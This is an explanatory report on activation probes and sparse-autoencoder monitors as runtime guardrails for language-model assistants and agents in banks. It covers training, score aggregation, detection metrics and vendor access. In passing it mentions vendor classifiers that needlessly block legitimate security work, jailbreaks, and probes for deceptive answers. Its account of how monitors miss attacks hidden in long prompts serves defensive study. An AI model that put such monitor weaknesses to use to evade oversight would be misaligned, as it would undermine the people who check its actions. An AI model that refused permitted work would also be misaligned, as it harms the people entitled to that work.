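# Activation monitors as runtime guardrails in financial and enterprise AI systems

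## What an activation monitor is and where it sits in a business system

An activation monitor is a safety control for a large language model, the type of AI behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini. As the model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. The monitor passes some of these to a small classifier, called a probe, which estimates whether a specific condition holds, such as whether the text contains personal data or the model is about to take a risky action. If the estimate is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm and the surrounding software responds.

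The more familiar control is a text-based guardrail, a filter or second language model that judges only the written input and output. Companies can use this, an activation monitor, or both. The choice matters to banks because they are starting to use language models for work where mistakes are expensive. Barclays uses Anthropic's Claude for internal knowledge retrieval and client-service workflows, according to Business Quarter's *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), by Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, lists regulatory compliance, investment advice and algorithmic trading among the financial uses of these models.

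### The path of one request

Suppose a customer types into a bank's assistant: "Pay my new landlord £900. The account details are in the email I attached." The bank's software combines this message with its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the attached email into a single text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The prompt is then split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

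Each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the list and from the preceding tokens, then adds that result to the list. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the list holds 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers, so a single token produces about 131,000 numbers in the residual stream alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the layers again to generate the next token.

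The resulting text may be an answer for the customer, or it may be a tool call, a formatted instruction that the bank's software carries out, such as paying a given amount into a given account. A model that works through a task by making tool calls and using their results is an agent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater's follow-up to their 2025 paper, focuses on the moment just before the call, because a trade or a client instruction can be impossible to undo.

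A text-based guardrail can check the customer's message before it reaches the model and the model's output before anyone receives or executes it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes an open-source library for running probes on live models, notes that the filter usually checks a streamed reply in chunks. The guardrail has no text to examine between input and output, but an activation monitor can score the prompt after the model has processed it and before the reply begins, then score each new token. In the landlord example, the monitor could raise an alarm before the model has written the payment instruction.

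Even without this head start, a text filter can prevent the payment if the bank's software holds the finished tool call until the filter approves it. But the filter cannot act until there is text, and it cannot use evidence that the text does not contain. The amount of extra evidence in the activations varies by type of failure and has to be measured.

A monitor can also read activations from a model other than the one that writes the answer. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reads them from a sidecar model, which is a smaller, second model that processes the same messages.

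### From alarm to response

The monitor includes both the probe and the software's response to it. The mildest response is to log the alarm and let the request continue. If the probe indicates that the model has no good basis for its answer, the software can retrieve relevant documents and have the model try again. It can also remove personal data from a message, hold a reply until an employee has reviewed it, or block the request. In Khatri's library, a probe can return one of three signals (continue, flag or abort), and the company's own software handles the rest.

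For agents, Tatsat and Shater propose a more detailed scheme with two probes. One estimates whether the task calls for a tool at the current step, and the other estimates how serious the consequences of the next tool call would be. If the first score is high and the agent has no call planned, the software pauses or asks for review, since the agent may be about to answer from memory when it should look something up. If the first score is low and a call is planned, the software flags the call as possibly unnecessary. If the risk score is high, the software blocks the call, asks a human to approve it, or runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot do damage. Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on recorded and benchmark tasks but did not deploy the full set of responses at a bank.

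The response to an alarm determines how many mistakes the probe can be allowed to make. A needless log entry does almost no harm, but a needless review takes up an employee's time, and a needless block delays a tenant's rent payment. Anthropic lets its first-stage probe have a fairly high rate of false alarms because an alarm only sends the conversation to a stronger classifier, which the customer doesn't notice.

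### Probes and features

A probe begins with labelled examples, such as a few thousand messages marked as containing or not containing personal data. Engineers run the examples through the language model, store the activations and fit a classifier to them. The language model itself does not change. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

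$$\text{score} = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or above the threshold.

A probe of this kind can be accurate and still tell a reviewer very little, since 4,096 weights have no obvious meaning. The individual numbers in an activation do not help much either. Language models represent far more concepts than they have numbers to hold them, so a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that tries to untangle them. Its first half, the encoder, rewrites the activation as a much longer list, and its second half rebuilds the original activation from that list. In the version that Tatsat and Shater set out in 2025,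 training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where $x'$ is the rebuilt activation, $h$ is the long list and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term punishes inaccurate rebuilding. The second punishes large entries in the long list, which pushes most of them to zero.

Each entry in the long list is a feature, and many features match something recognisable. In an example from the Barclays analysts, asking a model for the capital of France activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. Another language model usually labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and writing a short description, such as "references to London". Because the label summarises only those examples, it can miss other things the feature responds to. An SAE probe takes these features as its input instead of the raw activation.

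### Measuring a monitor

Nearly every study of these monitors uses the same three measures, all of which can be computed from a small invented example. Ten messages reach the bank's assistant, and the probe gives each one a score. Five of the messages contain personal data that the bank wants to keep out of the system, so these count as harmful.

| Message | Contains personal data | Score |
|---|---|---|
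| A | yes | 0.92 |
| B | yes | 0.81 |
| C | no | 0.74 |
| D | yes | 0.66 |
| E | yes | 0.58 |
| F | no | 0.42 |
| G | yes | 0.31 |
| H | no | 0.25 |
| I | no | 0.12 |
| J | no | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.50, messages A to E raise alarms. Four of the five harmful messages are caught, so the detection rate (often called the true-positive rate, or recall) is 4/5, or 80%. Message C is a false alarm, the only one among the five harmless messages, so the false-positive rate is 1/5, or 20%. These two rates together are the monitor's operating point.

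Both figures change with the threshold. At 0.80 the false alarm disappears, but the monitor flags only A and B, so the detection rate falls to 40%. At 0.30 the monitor catches all five harmful messages but also flags two harmless ones, C and F.

The third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless messages make 25 pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in 21 of them. The exceptions are C against D, E and G, and F against G. AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

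AUROC is useful for comparing two probes before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it is a poor guide to how a probe will perform in practice. The invented probe has an AUROC of 0.84 whether the bank sets the threshold at 0.80 and misses three in five of the messages it should flag, or sets it at 0.30 and flags two in five harmless messages. A bank that can tolerate very few false alarms needs to know the detection rate at a threshold strict enough to meet that limit, which even a good AUROC doesn't show.

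### Why companies want one

The plainest reason to use an activation monitor is cost. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service, according to Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A probe on the main model avoids most of this cost because the model computes its activations anyway. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its earlier text classifiers added 23.7% to its computing costs, while its newer system, in which a probe screens every exchange, adds about 1%. Some of that saving comes from sending only suspicious conversations to the expensive classifier, which a company could also do with a cheap text filter.

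The cost argument is much weaker against small text filters than against large ones. Goodfire, the interpretability company that built Rakuten's monitor, reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that a compact text classifier trained specifically to find personal data equalled Goodfire's SAE probe on one measure of detection and beat it on another. A company that needs to detect only one well-defined thing may not need activations at all. Goodfire's case for probes rests more on the claim that once a company is reading activations for one purpose, further probes need less training data and add almost nothing to the running cost.

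Timing matters most for agents. An ordinary log records a payment only after the software has made it, and an early error can spoil every later step of a long task because the agent keeps working from the wrong result. This is Tatsat and Shater's main argument for reading the model's state before each action. The argument is strong against relying on logs, but weaker against a filter that inspects each finished tool call before release, since that filter also acts before the payment is made. The case for adding a probe to such a filter depends on whether the probe catches errors that the written call does not reveal. The clearest candidate is a call that the agent should have made but did not, since it leaves no text for the filter to inspect.

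Another motive for regulated firms is to keep records that someone can examine later. The 2025 Barclays paper presents transparency and accountability as critical in finance and predicts that supervisors will ask for more of both. An SAE probe can add to these records by producing, along with its score, a ranked list of labelled features that contributed to the alarm. In a table comparing the options, the 2026 paper rates output logs as low in usefulness for audit, probes on raw activations as medium and SAE probes as high. Those ratings are the two analysts' own judgement, and no auditor tested them. The same paper reports that the raw probes predicted better than the SAE probes on held-out data from the source they were trained on, so a bank that wants the more readable record may have to accept more errors. The listed features account for the probe's score, but the experiments did not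 establish that they caused the model's action.

### Who uses them

Google and Anthropic run probes on their own models to catch misuse. Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, drawing on the work of Kramár and colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude in real time. Anthropic's best-known performance figure, alarms on 0.05% of traffic, comes from a "shadow deployment" described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The term ordinarily means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Rakuten uses SAE probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of SAEs for guardrails in an enterprise. Barclays staff have published research, and the 2025 paper carries a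 notice that its views are not necessarily the bank's. The trade publication Risk.net calls the Barclays system a "research setup" in the summary of its article *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026).

A news search in December 2026 found no bank that has confirmed running an activation monitor in production. This is weak evidence that none does, since banks seldom publish details of their internal controls. One practical obstacle is that a bank usually can't read the activations of a model it rents. Barclays analysts tested their agent monitor on GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download and run, but the bank is rolling out Claude, a rented model, across its daily operations.

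## How a probe turns internal states into a score

A bank building a probe to detect personal data must choose the training texts, the layer the probe reads, the method for fitting its weights, and the rule for combining the scores of thousands of tokens into one. In Google's tests, the choice of combining rule made the difference between missing 3% and missing 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts.

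### From labelled texts to weights

A probe learns whatever separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones, which may not be the difference its builders intended. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this problem in a detector they had been building for harmful requests. Their harmful examples were all instructions, while their harmless ones included questions, so a question mark was one of the best signs that a request was harmless. Kramár and colleagues guard against such shortcuts with "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A bank's hard negatives might include invoice numbers that look like account numbers.

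Companies often use a language model to write their examples, but this introduces its own shortcuts. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In the first batch, particular words revealed which kind each conversation was. The team then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about them in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded ambiguous examples and any that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by a few words.

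Harmful examples can also be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten spam emails. Pairing these with 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of an equal number, raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by about nine percentage points. Doubling the spam examples with emails written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, the synthetic emails made most probes worse, apparently because the probes picked up the model's writing style. The larger set of ordinary emails did not clearly help when the same probes were tested on spam text messages, so a bank shouldn't count on adding ordinary examples to cover new kinds of traffic.

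Engineers also have to choose which layer's activations to save. No layer is best for every model. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues tried many layers of Llama 3.3 70B and settled on layer 31 of 80. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got their best results about three quarters of the way up a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Storing activations costs little for short texts. McKenzie and colleagues kept all their data and activations in 414 gigabytes, for less than $10 a month.

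The next step is to fit the weights. A linear probe gives token $j$ a raw score $s_j = w^\top x_j$, where $x_j$ is the token's activation. Some rule $f$ combines the token scores into one number for the whole text, which then goes through the logistic function:

$$p = \sigma(f + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights to make this total, called the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \left[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

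Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A harmful text adds 0.11 to the total when the probe scores it 0.9 and 2.3 when the probe scores it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

A probe's performance depends slightly on the random numbers training starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 different starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. This typically lowered their combined measure of misses and false alarms by 0.003. The gap between simple averaging and their best design was 0.039, thirteen times as large.

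### Combining the token scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Suppose a customer attaches a contract of 10,000 tokens, and ten consecutive tokens in it are somebody's account details. The probe scores those ten at 5 and the other 9,990 at −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $b$ be zero and let the monitor raise an alarm whenever the combined score is zero or higher. The mean is

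$$\frac{10 \times 5 - 9{,}990 \times 1}{10{,}000} = -0.994$$

which is almost exactly what the contract would score without any account details. In a 50-token message, the same ten tokens would give a mean of 0.2 and raise the alarm. This effect is called dilution, and the other rules are different ways of dealing with it.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed an exponential moving average, or EMA, which gives recent tokens more weight than earlier ones:

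$$\text{EMA}_j = \beta s_j + (1-\beta)\,\text{EMA}_{j-1}, \qquad \text{EMA}_0 = 0$$

The text's score is the highest value the average reaches. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the setting Google used, the contract's average rises from −1 to 4.99 over the ten account tokens.

An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get. In Google's version, a small neural network first transforms each activation $x_j$ into a new list $y_j$. Each of $K$ "heads" then takes its own weighted average, and the probe adds up the results:

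$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_k^\top y_j}\,(v_k^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_k^\top y_j}}$$

The learned list $q_k$ sets each token's weight, and $v_k$ sets its score. The weighting offsets dilution only if it favors the relevant tokens strongly enough. In the contract, with one head, each account token needs about 200 times the weight of an ordinary token to bring the score up to zero. In a million-token document, it would need about 20,000 times the weight. In a 100-token message, twice the weight is enough, so training on short messages does little to push a probe toward larger ratios.

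MultiMax, one of Google's own designs, drops the averaging. Each head takes the single highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j \,(v_k^\top y_j)$$

With one head the contract scores 5, however long it is.

McKenzie and colleagues introduced a compromise called the maximum of rolling means. The probe slides a window along the text, averages the scores inside it, and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues combined this with attention weights and a window of ten tokens. For one head, the score is

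$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

The window that covers exactly the ten account tokens scores 5.

Averaging over a window helps prevent false alarms caused by a single token. Suppose the contract contains no account details, but one harmless token scores 6. MultiMax returns 6 and the EMA peaks at 2.5, so both raise a false alarm, while an evenly weighted window of ten tokens averages only −0.3. Longer texts are more likely to contain such a token.

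### What happened on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on prompts padded with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team trained all but one of the probes below only on short texts, and also used short texts to choose the thresholds.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
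| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long texts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling means with attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |

These results closely match the arithmetic of the contract. Averaging over the whole text hid the attacks, and relying on a single peak caused false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes trigger too often on long texts.

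Training on long texts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, because the stored activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without that expense, and Google's team chose it for their further experiments. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's sliding-window probe is similar, but it averages the scores of all windows, giving more weight to high ones, while the rolling-window probe keeps only the highest score.

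A short window works well when the evidence sits in one place, such as an account number, but poorly when it is spread across a conversation. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention probes beat the rolling window at detecting high-stakes exchanges, a judgment that often depends on the whole context. The best rule can vary even within one field. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested ways of classifying text on environmental, social and governance topics, which investors use to judge companies. Reading only the last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content. A bank therefore has to test the rule on each property it wants to detect.

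Text-based guardrails have this problem too. *LongGuard* (2026) measured the share of weight that safety classifiers gave an unsafe passage in their decisions, and found that it fell as harmless text accumulated around the passage. It recovered when the unsafe passage was repeated throughout the text, so the cause was dilution, not length itself. In Google's tests, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks it was asked to judge, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%.

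### How a sparse autoencoder changes the input

All of these rules also work on the features of a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard formulas for the feature list $h$ and the rebuilt activation $x'$, which in the notation used here are

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

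ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by the corresponding entry of $h$ and adding the results.

The training penalty on large entries, $\alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$, influences which directions the network learns. For example, two features pointing along the axes can rebuild the activation (3, 4) with entries of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\alpha$. One feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it equally well with a single entry of 5, for a penalty of $5\alpha$. If many activations lie along that line, training will tend to produce a feature for that direction. Researchers hope that such common directions correspond to concepts the model uses.

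Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly. Tillman and Mossing's SAE had about 512,000 features and kept the 64 largest for each token during training. Training an SAE needs no labels, but it needs a lot of text and computing. Theirs processed more than 140 billion tokens. A company without a ready-made SAE for its model must train one before it can train an SAE probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, average each feature over the harmful examples and over the harmless ones, keep the 16 or 128 features with the biggest difference, and fit a simple logistic probe to those alone. To cover a whole text, engineers can first take each feature's highest value at any token, which is called max-pooling. Tillman and Mossing found that this helps with SAE features but not with raw activations, whose individual numbers have no clear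 meaning. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a classifier for toxic text that needs no trained probe weights because it applies a rule directly to a few features.

### Whether features beat raw activations

In the two most thorough early tests, SAE probes did worse than other probes on new kinds of data. They were expected to do better because an SAE probe uses a few features, each close to a concept, which should give it less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

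Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including under conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as few examples, wrong labels and shifted data. SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of the tasks. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6% in a sample of 60 tasks, but only because the competing probes read just the last token. When the researchers added attention probes to the comparison, the figure fell to 8.7%.

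A feature that works well in one language can fail in another. A feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC was 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

Smith and colleagues tested probes for detecting harmful requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. On new datasets and new jailbreaks, an ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999. Probes using about 20 SAE features did nearly as well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. This was partly because SAEs lose information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations $x'$ instead of the originals, its AUROC on new data fell by about 0.04 to 0.05. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and linear ones.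 After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

Tillman and Mossing reported more positive results, with max-pooled SAE probes generally beating raw probes when there was plenty of training data. The SAE probes generalised worse in two of four tests on shifted data. However, the raw probes read only the last token, so the comparison may have the problem that Kantamneni and colleagues identified.

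That objection does not apply to Goodfire, which tuned attention probes extensively and still found that SAE probes generalized better from synthetic messages to Rakuten's real ones. Goodfire suggests four possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real data may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE was smaller, with eight features for each number in the activation, while earlier work mostly used 32. Rakuten's probe labels individual tokens rather than whole prompts. And much of the data is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

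The language explanation has the most direct evidence, because raw probes did at least as well as SAE probes when Goodfire used only English data. This explanation also fits the "living room" failure, since Goodfire trained its SAE on Japanese as well as English text. The synthetic-data explanation has some outside support from Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, where SAE probes kept improving with ten or twenty times as many machine-written examples, while other probes got worse. Still, Goodfire's result comes from one task, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools.

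Most work from 2026 favours raw activations over SAE features when labels are available. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations in which the true features are known. Probes on the raw activations scored 0.974 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) improved SAEs' results on new data by changing how they are trained, but raw probes still did better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs can fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts.

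SAE features can still outperform raw activations when a company has no harmful examples to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors on safe text alone, to flag anything unusual. Switching one of them from raw activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806.

Korznikov and colleagues also question whether SAE features match their labels. They trained SAEs while keeping parts of the network at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When used for probing, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A readable list of features is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

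For a bank with a reasonable set of labelled examples, the sensible default is a probe on raw activations. An SAE probe is worth testing alongside it when the traffic is multilingual, the training data is synthetic, or reviewers need something they can inspect. SAE features are also useful for checking the training data, and Smith and colleagues used them to find the question-mark flaw in theirs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw, in which machine-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space, but they could also find it by looking at which words most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

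### Readable does not mean used

An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses that information to decide what to do. It may not even show that the model represents the property, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks. In the first, a control task, researchers give words random labels and train a new probe on them. If the new probe does almost as well as the original, the original's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the property. To check whether the model uses the information, researchers remove from the activations the direction that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

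*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth-detecting probe on Gemma 2 9B, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers ranked the model's SAE features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

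The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked the features on half of the questions and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The features that the probe relied on therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but how much the probe relied on a feature was a poor guide to how much the feature affected the answer. The size of this mismatch varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent the link between a concept and its broader category. In Qwen3 14B, the link was often readable but had little influence on the model's predictions, while in two Llama models it had much more.

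Whether the model uses the information a probe detects hardly matters for a personal-data monitor, because an account number in a message is a problem either way. It matters much more for a probe meant to detect lying or an imminent risky payment. Such a probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the behaviour in its training examples, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, and it can fail without warning when one occurs without the other.

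## Who can read the activations: hosted, rented and sidecar models

To attach a probe, a company needs to control the software that runs the model. A bank has this control if it runs an open-weight model, either on its own hardware or on a cloud provider's. If it rents a model through a vendor's API, it sends text and gets text back, and the activations stay on the vendor's computers.

### What vendors return

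OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists seven kinds of extra output that customers can request, such as the sources of a web search. None is an activation or a probe score. The closest is a list of token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word it wrote.

Token probabilities are a rough measure of a model's uncertainty. If a model answers "no" with a probability of 52% and gave "yes" 47%, a bank has reason to check the answer. But the probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model may split its probability between "£900" and "900 pounds" even when it gives almost none to any other amount.

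OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't provide even token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop any request for them unless reasoning, the working a model writes before it answers, is turned off, and these two models don't allow that. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, so a bank can get either token probabilities or reasoning from them, but not both at once.

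The feature has also been unreliable. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted token probabilities as a confidence signal reported that the list came back empty whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that some requests caused server errors on GPT-5.2 but worked on GPT-5.1.

Other vendors offer little more. Anthropic's interface for calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's equivalent interface for Gemini did not support them either, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. A search in December 2026 found no vendor that gives customers probe scores or feature readings from a closed model, or lets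 them run their own probes on one.

### Four routes

A company that wants to monitor a language model can choose among four routes, or combine them.

| Route | What it can detect | Main cost | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host an open-weight model and probe it | Properties of the text and of the model's own state | Hardware, staff and a somewhat weaker model | The company |
| Rely on the vendor's monitors | Whatever the vendor chooses to look for | Needless refusals and alerts with little detail | The vendor |
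| Probe a sidecar model | Properties of the text the company can see | Running a second model on every message | The company |
| Use text filters and token probabilities | Properties of the visible text, and doubt about wording | Small for a compact filter, large for a second top model | The company, as far as the vendor supplies the probabilities |

### Hosting an open-weight model

A company that hosts an open-weight model can read every activation but gives up access to the best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude, Fable 5.2,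 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A bank that rules out Chinese models is therefore about three months further behind.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag may be longer on unfamiliar work, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

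Open-weight models' lag of a few months may not matter for much of a bank's work. Dheeraj Pandey, whose company DevRev sells customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as the best closed ones on DevRev's own benchmark of business tasks (*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

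However, using an open-weight model does not by itself give a customer access to its activations. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic observed by Vercel, a software company, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That traffic passes through a gateway, which forwards each request to the provider running the model, so these customers, like Claude's, get back text rather than activations.

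The cost of hosting depends mostly on the model's size. Open-weight models range from under one billion parameters to nearly three trillion. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that Barclays analysts probed, needs about 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one large AI chip. A model with three trillion parameters needs about 3,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. That takes 16 chips with 192 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for conversations.

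If each chip rents for $4 an hour, a round figure invented for illustration, sixteen of them running all year cost about $560,000. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. With three input tokens for every output token, the average is $20 per million, so $560,000 would buy about 28 billion tokens a year, or 77 million a day. A bank that uses fewer would pay more to host a model than to rent Astra. The true break-even point is higher, because the bank would also need engineers and spare capacity to host, and could rent an open-weight model for less than Astra.

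Probing is also harder with the largest models. The popular serving program vLLM gives add-on software only the model's final scores for the next token, so Khatri had to attach the Undercurrent library to undocumented parts of the program. By default, the library won't run when vLLM spreads a model across several worker processes, as it normally does when a model is too big for one chip. Users can override this, but for now a bank will find it easier to probe a 27-billion-parameter model than a frontier-sized one.

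### Relying on the vendor's monitors

A vendor can see the activations, the raw reasoning and any instructions it adds to the customer's prompt. But the monitors that vendors describe publicly mostly enforce the vendors' own policies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes real-time classifiers for misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic checks every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for offensive hacking techniques and for biology questions that could serve both research and weapons. These classifiers are not meant to catch leaked account numbers or invented interest rates.

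They can also block a bank's legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its classifiers may stop defensive security tasks that initially look like attacks, and a bank's security team routinely does such tasks.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a Claude classifier blocks a request, the customer gets a refusal with a policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. AWS passes the same details to companies that rent Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. A bank can use the category to route the request elsewhere, but it doesn't get a score, so it can't see which requests were almost blocked or choose its own threshold.

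OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a newer service that is much closer to what a bank needs. The service checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It reviews the model's actions and reasoning, including reasoning that customers cannot read. OpenAI can send alerts from its API, its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT to a company's own servers.

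The service has gaps that matter for payments. It runs asynchronously, so the agent carries on during the check and the money may have been sent before the alert arrives. It does not cover Chat Completions, an older interface that OpenAI still supports. An alert includes at most a category description, and may include no reason if the customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data. OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

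### What the text already contains

A company that rents its model can run its own monitor only on text. How much it loses depends on what the activations contain that the text does not. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if the monitor can see all the text the model used, the activations contain no extra information.

Let $O$ be everything visible at the moment of the check, and let $Y$ be what the monitor is trying to detect, such as an unsafe next action. The model computes its activation $A$ from the text by a fixed calculation, $A = f_\theta(O)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. It follows that

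$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left side measures how much $A$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $O$. It is zero because $O$ determines $A$. Any alarm rule $h$ applied to the activation is also a rule applied to the text, $h(f_\theta(O))$, so the best possible text-based monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe.

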